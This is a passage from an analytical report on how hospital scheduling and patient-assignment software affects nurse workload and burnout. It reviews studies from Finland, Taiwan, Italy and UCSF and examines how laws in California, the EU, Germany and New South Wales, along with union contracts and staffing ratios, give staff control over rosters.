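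In other ways, the model is too optimistic. A patient who suddenly gets worse may need several things at once and occupy two nurses for an hour. Nurses also get tired, but in the model they work at the same average speed throughout a 12-hour shift.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that nurses help one another. When nurses are busy 90% of the time, a task waits 1.5 task times if five nurses share all their work, compared with 9 if a nurse works alone. Real wards fall in between, because it takes time to learn about a colleague's patient. If a hospital assigns each patient to one nurse and judges nurses only on their own patients, nurses have less reason to help, and waits move closer to those of a nurse working alone.

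This table shows why planning for every nurse to be busy nearly all the time leaves so little spare capacity for an ordinary bad hour, but a hospital shouldn't use it to choose staffing levels.

### What happens when hospitals fill up

There is some evidence that real hospitals also reach a point where they stop coping. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015) argue in *Stress on the Ward* that safety suffers once a hospital has used up both its spare capacity and the measures managers normally take when work builds up.

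Cambridge Judge Business School's *Researchers identify the safety tipping point at which hospitals fail* (2014) describes a study of 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. All had one of six conditions with a high risk of death, such as a heart attack or heart failure. Deaths rose sharply once occupancy passed 92.5%. About 17% of the patients experienced such crowding in their first seven days, and the researchers attributed one in seven deaths in that group to high occupancy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The Tipping Point*.

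The imaginary 24-bed unit is 92% full with 22 patients and 96% full with 23, so one admission would take it past 92.5%. But occupancy doesn't measure how busy nurses are, since a ward could be 80% full and badly short of staff, or 95% full and have enough. The German figure is also an average from two decades ago. The University of Basel's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* reports on a later study of more than 1.1 million cases at 102 Swiss hospitals, in which mortality sometimes rose well before hospitals were full. For these reasons, 92.5% would be an unreliable safe limit to build into a hospital's software.

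These studies counted deaths and did not measure staff burnout. They are relevant because crowding may harm patients partly by forcing staff to ration their attention, and staff who have to do that every week could plausibly burn out.

A hospital can protect itself against surges without keeping every bed fully staffed. Kuntz and colleagues discuss agreements between nearby hospitals to divert admissions or move staff during a surge. These agreements make extreme days rarer without changing average occupancy. In an interview for *Hospital Safety Tipping Point Reached At Well Below Full Occupancy*, Kuntz estimated that flexible capacity could cost up to 40% less than a fully staffed bed and be comparably safe.

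Good forecasts would make such flexibility easier to use, but it may depend on nurses waiting at home to find out whether they have to come in. If the hospital neither pays them for that time nor limits how often it calls, it reduces strain on the ward by making nurses' days off more stressful.

### Letting staff enter their own shifts

The largest controlled studies of scheduling software and hospital staff's wellbeing come from Finland. They examine participatory scheduling, in which employees use the software to enter the shifts they want for the next three weeks, following their ward's rules on matters such as the minimum number of nights. Employees negotiate over clashes, and the head nurse approves the result. Because the software doesn't choose anyone's shifts, the studies show the effects of giving staff more control, not of using software to balance their workloads.

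All four studies compared users of the software with staff or wards that kept traditional scheduling. Hospitals and wards chose whether to adopt the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Mostly the same researchers carried out all four studies, using overlapping data, so the results are not independent.

*The effects of using participatory working time scheduling software on working hour characteristics and wellbeing* (Karhula, Turunen and colleagues, 2020) followed 677 employees from 2015 to 2017, 283 of whom switched to participatory scheduling. Compared with the others, those who switched had about three times the odds of reporting high rather than moderate control over their shifts. They were less often very sleepy around evening shifts, but this was one of many outcomes tested and could be due to chance. The study found no clear change in work–life conflict, general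 health or how long people slept.

Staff with more control also worked more long shifts. The share of shifts lasting at least 12 hours rose from 6.8% to 8.3% among those using the software but hardly changed in the comparison group. Nurses may have chosen long days to get more days off in a row. The software used traffic-light colours to mark tiring shift patterns, which may have kept the increase small.

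A larger study, *The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being* (Shiri, Karhula and colleagues, 2021), analysed 2,025 employees over two years and weighted the data to make users and non-users of the software more alike. Users had a 30% lower risk of sleeping six hours or less and a 26% lower risk of rating their ability to work as poor.

Psychological distress is the study's closest measure to burnout, and its result was unclear. Users' risk of distress was 17% lower, but the margin of error ran from 34% lower to 5% higher. The published counts also show that all 402 people excluded for missing answers at follow-up came from the comparison group. Leaving them out could have changed the results if they were doing unusually well or badly.

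#### Two opposite results on sick leave

*The effects of using participatory working time scheduling software on sickness absence* (Turunen, Karhula and colleagues, 2020) compared 121 wards that used the software with 117 that didn't, covering about 9,000 employees between 2014 and 2017. Sick leave of one to three days fell by 7% on the wards with the software, and the effect grew over time.

Two years later, much the same team found the opposite in *The Time-Varying Effect of Participatory Shift Scheduling on Working Hour Characteristics* (Turunen, Karhula and colleagues, 2022), which followed 16,488 employees from 2015 to 2019. By the third year, users took 0.8 more days of short sick leave a year than expected, an increase of 22%. They also worked more weekends.

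Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. The first used ward averages, while the second followed people who stayed in hospital shift work for all five years. If worn-out nurses left a ward and healthier ones replaced them, its average sick leave could fall even as sick leave rose among those who stayed. Hiring more staff to cover absences could also lower a ward's average by dividing its sick days among more people.

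The 22% increase is less alarming than it looks because it comes only from the 1,847 employees who started using the software in 2017. The average increase over the whole study was 6%. Short absences also don't always mean illness, and the researchers had no diagnoses. The increase was smaller, at 15%, among staff who had also used a tool that checks schedules for tiring patterns, but they chose to use it, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

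More control over schedules doesn't always bring more benefit. Turunen and colleagues cite a Danish study of two kinds of flexible scheduling, in which health and recovery improved more in the group whose control had increased less. Karhula and colleagues point to earlier research in which some employees felt that their coworkers used the new freedom unfairly.

Tucker, Epstein and Dahlgren (2026) note in *Promoting Sustainable Work Hours Through Participatory Scheduling* that participatory scheduling is common in Swedish healthcare but varies substantially between workplaces. The Finnish results may not hold on a ward where the manager rewrites most of what staff enter.

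### Software that evens out the work

The Taiwanese system studied by Shia and colleagues builds the roster and is designed to share shifts equally. The researchers compared six months of manual scheduling in 2023 with the following six months of software scheduling for 156 nurses in eight departments of a 671-bed hospital. Nurses' satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, and the share of their preferences that were met rose from 72% to 88%. A measure of how unevenly shifts were spread fell by half.

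Along with the software, the hospital gave nurses an hour of training, let them see which factors had influenced their shifts, and put their elected representative on a committee that reviewed fairness every month. Any of these could have made them happier. There was no comparison group, so the cause could also have been something else that changed at the hospital halfway through the year.

Some of the published counts are hard to believe. The paper reports that new nurses worked exactly 69 night shifts, 69 weekend shifts, 69 overtime shifts and 69 sets of consecutive nights before the change, and exactly 49 of each afterwards. It also gives a total of 164 night shifts for the first six months, but eight departments with one nurse each at night would need more than 1,400. The claim that the software eliminated bias against new nurses relies on these counts, so it needs checking against the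 original rosters.

In interviews, managers said that being able to explain shift assignments reduced complaints. But 11 of the 24 nurses interviewed described tension when the software prioritized equal shares over something they badly wanted. The explanation helped them understand the decision but did not make the shift easier to work.

#### A council that argues with the roster

A 192-bed private hospital in Italy went further by having a council of nurses discuss the rosters its software drafts. The hospital had high turnover and worsening conflict over shifts when it introduced the program, Dream-Shift, which drafts rosters from staffing rules and nurses' preferences. *AI-Mediated Participation and People Sustainability* (Virgillito and Ledda, 2026) is based on observations of six council meetings in 2025, internal documents and comments collected from the wards.

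In one recurring conflict, a nurse wanted a particular weekend off. The software's draft roster showed that granting the request would leave a few colleagues with most of the night shifts over the following weeks. The nurses on the council decided that a temporary swap would be fair, with priority in the next roster as compensation.

Nurses also found it easier to plan their lives because they saw draft schedules earlier. Managers took less blame for unpopular shifts because they could point to the rules that caused them. One nurse told the council that although not everything was perfect, "at least I know why I have that shift."

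This is evidence that the process felt fairer, though it comes mostly from what people said in front of colleagues at meetings. Virgillito and Ledda looked at the hospital's figures on turnover and engagement but did not claim that the software had improved them. They studied only the early months, and the council might have reduced the conflict even with a roster made by hand.

#### Infusion centres in San Francisco

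Of these cases, only UCSF Health uses software to balance patients among nurses during the day. Its infusion centres had long used software from LeanTaaS to spread out appointments, because many patients want their infusions between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. Staff complained that some nurses still had more work than others. They asked for a tool to display acuity, but Marisa Quinn, the director of nursing for infusion services, found none with good evidence behind it. Quinn told TechTarget that the patient who looks easiest often turns out to need the most work. UCSF and LeanTaaS developed a patient assignment tool instead.

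The charge nurse can reject a suggestion, for example when a patient reacts badly to an infusion. In surveys, nurses viewed their assignments more favorably after a pilot than before it, and 75% said afterwards that their work was better paced. Quinn said the aim was to make the job more sustainable, not to save money.

Quinn also credits the tool with lower burnout, but the article gives no burnout figures and doesn't report how many nurses answered. The department held weekly meetings with staff while introducing the tool, and these may have helped too. The result may not apply to medical wards, which can't schedule cases of pneumonia the way an infusion centre can move an appointment from noon to nine o'clock.

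### When the same software monitors staff

Load-balancing software needs a record of how much work each nurse has, and managers could use the same record to judge performance. Using it that way may do more harm than the balancing does. In the 2024 survey of employees in all industries used in Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), computer programs monitored the performance of 19% of employees, allocated tasks to 18% and set the working hours of 10%.

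Employees managed by software reported more job strain, meaning that the demands of their job exceeded their resources for meeting them. The link was strongest for scheduling and performance monitoring and weakest for task allocation. In jobs that were already strained, monitoring was associated with slightly more exhaustion and work-family conflict, and slightly less engagement, than the strain alone would explain. Task allocation did not change these effects of strain, and automated scheduling seemed to reduce them slightly.

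Only this study reports on exhaustion, one of burnout's three dimensions. But it surveyed people at one time, so it can't show whether the monitoring or the exhaustion came first. Employers may be more likely to introduce monitoring where the work is already intense. The figures also combine hospitals with banks, warehouses and many other workplaces.

Scheduling and monitoring can be hard to separate. The Taiwanese system calculates a "professionalism score" for each nurse, 35% of which comes from performance evaluations, and balances it against fatigue when assigning shifts. Almost two-thirds of the nurses said the software's explanations had shown them how to improve their scheduling priority. Some may welcome this as a way to get better shifts, while others may feel constantly assessed.

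*Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (Martín, Jelenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 publications from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that managing people with software tends to increase time pressure and reduce workers' control, which raises the risk of stress and burnout. Some of this research is about platform work, such as jobs assigned through an app, where workers have fewer protections than most hospital staff. The search for journal articles relied on the term "algorithmic management", so it would have missed the 2022 Finnish study of sick leave, which doesn't use the term in its title or abstract. The review therefore probably applies more to gig work than to hospital rosters.

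### What the studies measured and who paid for them

| Study | Comparison group | Closest measure to burnout | Funding or sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (four studies) | Yes, but not randomised | Psychological distress, sleep and sick leave | The Finnish Work Environment Fund, NordForsk and the EU funded the two from 2020; staff of the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health led all four |
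| Taiwan | No | Satisfaction | Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council |
| Italy | No | Comments on fairness and stress | The EU and a University of Catania master's programme |
| UCSF | No | Pacing of assignments | UCSF surveyed its own nurses about a tool it had developed with LeanTaaS |
| European survey | Employees not managed by software | Exhaustion | An EU agency |

Public funding removes one reason for bias, but not all. The Taiwanese researchers had designed the system they evaluated, although they had no plans to sell it. Hartford's developers likewise measured nurses' satisfaction using their own software's score.

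### What separates good results from bad

The hospitals with encouraging results did not use the software mainly to cut staff. UCSF wanted to improve the pace of work, and the Italian hospital wanted to reduce conflict and turnover. No study compares hospitals that balanced workloads and maintained nurse staffing with those that balanced workloads and cut it, so the case for protecting nurses' spare time rests on queueing theory and research on crowded hospitals. The case is still strong because nurses need that time to handle work the forecast missed.

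Staff in these places could also influence the outcome. Finnish nurses entered their own shifts, the Italian council negotiated over drafts, and UCSF's charge nurses could reject an assignment. The Finnish evidence is the best of the three, and it suggests that more control probably improves sleep a little but may also lead people to choose long shifts and extra weekends that tire them. A ward that offers free choice should therefore warn staff about tiring patterns and limit the worst of them.

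Explanations seem to help when someone can act on them. In Taiwan, nurses who looked at the explanations more often were more satisfied, but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The Italian nurses could use what they learned to propose a swap. A nurse who learns from an app why a request failed, but finds nobody who can reconsider it, may end up angrier than before.

Timpani's critics describe nearly the opposite of these conditions. If they are right, more accurate workload scores would not be enough to prevent burnout at those hospitals.

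Hospitals that involve their staff may also be better places to work in other ways, which makes it hard to tell how much the software contributes. One early warning sign that is easy to check is a drop in nursing hours per patient after a hospital starts dividing work more evenly. Such a hospital is using the benefit to save money, and its nurses will probably be more tired.

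## What laws and union contracts let staff control

Most new laws on workplace AI cover how employers judge staff, and most on healthcare AI cover how clinicians treat patients, so most of these laws don't address rosters or patient assignments. A simple test of any rule is whether it lets a nurse change a shift, or a charge nurse change a patient assignment, in time to help. The laws California passed in 2026 mostly fail this test, and an older federal rule on nursing does better.

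### Who assigns patients under American federal law

Hospitals must meet certain conditions to be paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. One is that a registered nurse must assign each patient's nursing care to other nursing staff, taking account of the patient's needs and the qualifications and competence of the staff available (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020).

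Software that only advises, or that waits for a charge nurse to confirm its proposal, fits this rule easily. Software whose assignments stand unless someone objects is harder to reconcile with it, because if nobody looks at an assignment, no registered nurse has made it. A program that only evens out workload scores could also conflict with the rule's reference to competence by giving a new graduate a patient beyond their experience.

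A hospital might still comply without giving the charge nurse much power. The rule doesn't specify which registered nurse must assign the care, so a nurse in a distant office who has never seen the ward might qualify. Another condition requires nurses to follow the hospital's policies, which could include accepting the software's assignments except in emergencies. A charge nurse who disobeyed would have to argue that the policy conflicted with the federal rule.

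Nurses can report a breach to inspectors, but a later inspection won't change patient assignments for that shift. The rule covers patient assignments but not the roster, so it doesn't help a nurse who wants Saturday off.

### California's 2026 laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). On September 30, he vetoed the other two, which would have protected healthcare workers.

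#### Discipline and firing

SB 947 applies from July 1, 2027. Its final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bans employers from relying solely on an "automated decision system" to discipline or fire someone. The term covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a person's judgement. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) called SB 947 the first law of its kind in the United States.

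An employer that relies mainly on such a system to make a decision must have a person corroborate it, using the software's own data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on software, and describe the employee's own data on request.

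Software that produces workload scores probably meets the law's definition, but the law doesn't require anyone to review a roster or a patient assignment. It does ban employers from using such software to break labour or workplace safety laws. An employer could therefore violate it by using software that schedules nurses to work through legally required meal breaks, but not by using software that assigns a tiring but lawful run of shifts.

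The law could still help a charge nurse who often changes assignments. For example, a hospital might discipline a nurse because the software ranked them highest for overriding it. If most of that nurse's changes separated two confused patients, the nurse could argue that the ranking was misleading without the reasons. But a reviewer might only confirm from the log that the overrides happened, because the law doesn't explicitly require anyone to ask whether they were right. A hospital that used a plain count instead of a ranking might avoid the law altogether, since the law's definition excludes databases and other compilations of data.

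Once someone shows that the employer used such a system to make a disputed decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely mainly on the software or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although a court can also award punitive damages. The law covers the University of California, which runs the UCSF and UCLA hospitals, only if the university's governing board agrees.

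#### Professional judgement

AB 1979 takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a guide to the new rules by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that the clinician makes the final call, but this is true only for certain decisions.

*AB 1979* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed clinicians can use their own judgement when a "clinical decision support system" informs a patient's care. It defines the term as AI that helps with clinical decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. This definition clearly covers a program that recommends an antibiotic, but almost certainly not one that builds a staff roster.

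It is less clear whether the law covers patient assignment. Software that tells a nurse to see the patient in bed 12 first is advising on the timing of care. Choosing which nurse looks after that patient may affect how soon someone gets there, but it doesn't recommend a time. A charge nurse could rely on the law here only if it were read broadly. Holland & Knight mention an exemption for scheduling, but the statute applies it to patients' appointments and doesn't mention staff schedules.

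Another part of AB 1979, which doesn't depend on the definition of clinical decision support, may be more useful. It bans hospitals from using any tool that includes AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Since the Medicare rule requires a registered nurse to assign nursing care, a union could argue that AI cannot legally assign patients on its own in California.

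No court has considered that argument, and it may fail. A hospital could argue that assigning patients is an administrative function, or that the software isn't acting independently if a nurse approves its choices. The second defense may depend on whether the nurse had enough time and information to disagree. Enforcement would also be slow, because the law leaves it mostly to professional licensing boards.

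#### The vetoed protection for overrides

AB 2575 would have addressed the fear of punishment more directly. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's decision to override or rely on a clinical decision support system. A hospital policy requiring staff to accept the software's output would not have been a defence.

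The bill would probably not have protected a charge nurse who rejected a patient assignment, even if Newsom had signed it, because it defined clinical decision support the same way AB 1979 did. *A.B. 2575* (2026), a fact sheet from the California Nurses Association, the union that sponsored the bill, had listed staffing systems among the places where hospitals were introducing AI, but the final text doesn't mention such systems.

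Hospitals nevertheless opposed the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition of opponents, argued that clinicians use AI to assist with care, not to make decisions about it, and that the tools reduce burnout. The association's *Bill Tracker* added that the bill would have stopped hospitals from acting against a worker who overrode the software, even when a patient was harmed. That overstates the bill's effect, because workers would still have had to meet the usual standard of care, and an employer could have cited a failure to meet it as grounds for discipline.

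Holland & Knight report that one of Newsom's two reasons for the veto was that it would be impractical to prove an employer had acted "solely" because of an override. This wording would also have caused problems for nurses, since a hospital can often find a second reason to act, such as a late record or a sharp remark to a manager.

The other reason was that the Labor Commissioner, the state official who would have enforced the protection, lacks the expertise to judge clinical standards. To address this, the bill did not require the commissioner to decide whether a worker had met those standards. But if a hospital said it had punished a nurse for poor care and the nurse said the punishment was for the override, the commissioner would have struggled to tell who was right without assessing the care.

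If a clinical tool harmed a patient, AB 2575 would also have barred hospitals and software companies from escaping liability by arguing that the real cause was a nurse or other clinician's failure to override the tool. They could still have presented evidence that the clinician was partly at fault. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the veto message does not discuss this part of the bill.

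### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under point 4(b) of Annex III, these include AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of people's work, evaluates their performance, or allocates tasks based on their behaviour, personal traits or characteristics.

Many rosters may fall outside this definition, partly because the software that produces them may not count as AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its introductory recitals exclude those that only carry out rules written by people. The Yamanashi program searches for the best roster under written rules and ranked goals, so a European hospital could argue that a similar program is ordinary optimisation rather than AI. Forecasting software that uses machine learning is more likely to qualify. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers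 at the Negotiating Table* lists the definition as one of the gaps in the Act's protection for workers.

The other reason is the basis on which the software allocates work. A program that divides patients by acuity score uses information about the patients and may use none about the nurses' behaviour. The Taiwanese system would be easier to bring under the Act because it uses nurses' performance evaluations to assign shifts. Programs that match patients to nurses by experience fall between the two, because someone could reasonably call experience a personal characteristic. A nurse could also argue that software which moved them permanently to nights had changed the terms of their work, whatever information it used.

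#### The right to disregard a high-risk system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If patient assignment software counted as high-risk, someone would have to be able to change its assignments.

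But the hospital would choose that person. It could give the authority to a central scheduling team and leave the charge nurse to send messages. The articles don't set a minimum time for reviewing a decision or protect an overseer whose manager dislikes frequent overrides. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it doesn't require their agreement.

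These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would delay them until December 2, 2027, at the latest. A hospital whose software clearly counts as high-risk may not have to comply until then.

#### Decisions without real human involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

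*Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech.ro, gives the example of an employee who receives fewer shifts and can hardly tell whether the software recommended this or decided it. This matters because Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. One unpopular Tuesday night shift may also be too minor for the article to apply, but a steady loss of paid shifts probably wouldn't be.

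A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person approved it. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had been involved, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. By the same reasoning, if a manager approves a month of shifts for 28 nurses in 40 seconds, the decision may still count as solely automated.

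In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A nurse could try to apply this ruling to a score that determines who gets which shifts, though losing a shift is much less serious than being refused a loan.

Article 22 of the GDPR is poorly suited to correcting tonight's assignments because an employer normally has up to a month to respond to a request. It is more useful for challenging a pattern, such as three months in which the software gave one nurse most of the weekend shifts. If the challenge succeeds, a person must make the decision, but they may reach the same one as the software.

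Social Europe's essay points out that a system can comply with data protection law and still schedule people unfairly. A hospital that lawfully processes accurate data can still have too few nurses.

#### Stronger rights over rosters in Germany

National law can give staff more control than either EU law. Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over when the working day starts and ends and how hours are spread across the week. If the council and employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A private hospital with a works council therefore needs the council's agreement or the board's decision before it can impose the roster its software produces.

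This passes the test for shifts, but the right belongs to the council rather than to individual nurses, so a nurse who wants a Saturday off still has to persuade colleagues or a manager. The right doesn't cover which nurse looks after which patient, and the many hospitals run by churches come under separate rules.

#### The proposed Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that would cover algorithmic management in ordinary workplaces. The Platform Work Directive already requires human oversight of automated decisions, but only for work arranged through digital platforms, so it might protect a nurse who finds shifts through an app but not an employee on the same ward.

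According to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push for 'Quality Jobs Act'* (2026), the Commission's second consultation covered openness about automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring. Social Europe's essay recommends that the law also require risk assessments and independent human review. At the end of November 2026, the Commission had not published a proposal, though Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped it would adopt one in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on the text before it could bind a hospital.

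### Treating workload as a safety risk

A New South Wales bill introduced in November 2025 requires businesses to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that allocating work through a "digital work system" doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. Businesses have to consider whether the system creates excessive workloads or uses unreasonable measures of performance. The definition of a digital work system covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so a hospital couldn't avoid the duty by showing that its roster came from ordinary optimisation.

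The duty could apply even when software divides the work equally. The bill also lets union officials with workplace entry permits ask to inspect the system, which could help them learn how it weighs refused requests or missing nurses.

A safety duty doesn't specify which assignments a charge nurse should change, and the employer can argue that a lighter workload wasn't reasonably practicable because no other nurse was available. But safety law gives staff some ways to act before anyone becomes ill. In New South Wales, a trained health and safety representative elected by the workers can issue a notice requiring the employer to fix a breach. The employer must comply with the notice or challenge it.

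### What union contracts can add

A union contract can govern decisions that no AI law covers. American labour law requires employers to bargain with a recognised union over hours and working conditions, but many contracts leave other matters, such as the choice of equipment, to management.

The contract that gives nurses the final say over Clairvia's figures for hours of care comes close to passing the test. It can support a charge nurse who wants to change an assignment, and it gives the union grounds to ask for another nurse when the hours exceed what the shift can provide. It is also more precise than a promise that AI will support nurses and not replace them, which a hospital could keep without letting anyone change a schedule.

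Nurses in New York City won safeguards on AI in the contracts that followed their strike in early 2026. How much such safeguards help with scheduling depends on their wording. A clause that requires notice of new software gives the union time to object. A clause that protects jobs may prevent layoffs, but it doesn't change the schedule of a nurse assigned six shifts in a row. That nurse needs a clause that names someone on the unit who can change the schedule and sets a deadline for answering requests.

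Contracts can also replace legal rights. SB 947 doesn't apply to workers whose union contract clearly waives it, as long as the contract sets their pay and conditions and protects them from algorithmic management. The law doesn't set a minimum level for this protection. A union could trade the right to human review of discipline for control over rosters, which might benefit most of its members but hurt a nurse facing dismissal.

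Enforcement usually comes after the shift has ended. A nurse who thinks an assignment breaks the contract normally files a grievance, and an independent arbitrator may decide it months later. In 2023, an arbitrator ordered Mount Sinai Hospital in New York to pay nurses about $127,000 for understaffing its newborn intensive care unit. The award gave the hospital a financial reason to staff later shifts properly.

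### Ratios as a limit on software

A fixed nurse-to-patient ratio limits how many patients each nurse can have, whether a person or a program assigns them. California's hospital regulations allow no more than five patients per nurse on general medical and surgical wards and two in intensive care. Hospitals can't average the ratio across a unit or over a shift, so a hospital that gives one ward nurse six patients breaks the rule even if a colleague has four.

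For software, this is a hard constraint. Suppose the imaginary 24-bed unit has 22 patients and divides them as evenly as possible.

| Nurses with patients | Most patients for one nurse | Allowed under a limit of five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | No |

With four nurses, no arrangement satisfies the ratio, so the hospital has to find another nurse or move patients elsewhere. A ratio therefore affects staffing levels, which a charge nurse can't change by vetoing assignments. California also applies its limits during breaks. If one of five nurses goes to lunch, the other four can't take over all the patients, so somebody else has to cover, such as a charge nurse without patients.

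Staff can check a ratio by counting, without seeing the software's weights or understanding its forecast. This makes a ratio easier to enforce than a right to "meaningful" oversight, but work can be uneven even when the ratio is met. In the earlier six-patient example, the overloaded nurse was still well under a limit of five patients.

California requires hospitals to add nurses above the minimum when a patient classification system, its term for an acuity system, shows that patients need more care. A committee must review the system's reliability at least once a year, and at least half of its members must be registered nurses who provide direct care. Staff therefore have a formal role in checking the scores, but the rule doesn't let a nurse correct a score during a shift.

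Hospitals object to the cost of fixed ratios. Lowering the limit from five patients per nurse to four would raise the minimum for a full 24-bed unit from five nurses to six. Covering the extra position on two 12-hour shifts every day takes 8,760 hours a year, which would cost $525,600 before benefits at an assumed wage of $60 an hour.

They also object that ratios are inflexible. Under a limit of five patients per nurse, 25 patients need five nurses and 26 need six, even if the extra patient is almost ready to go home. If no sixth nurse is available, that patient may have to wait in the emergency department, where the delay could do more harm than a slightly heavier load on the ward. Software that adjusts staffing to patients' needs could in principle send a spare nurse to the ward that needs one most.

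That objection would be stronger if workload scores were accurate enough to set staffing, but different systems can score the same patients very differently. A hospital can also combine a ratio with flexible software by treating the ratio as the minimum and adding nurses when the software forecasts that patients will need more care. It then has to make sure the minimum doesn't become the target, because software built like Hartford's, which doesn't penalise extra work within the ratios, could keep every nurse at the legal limit all day.
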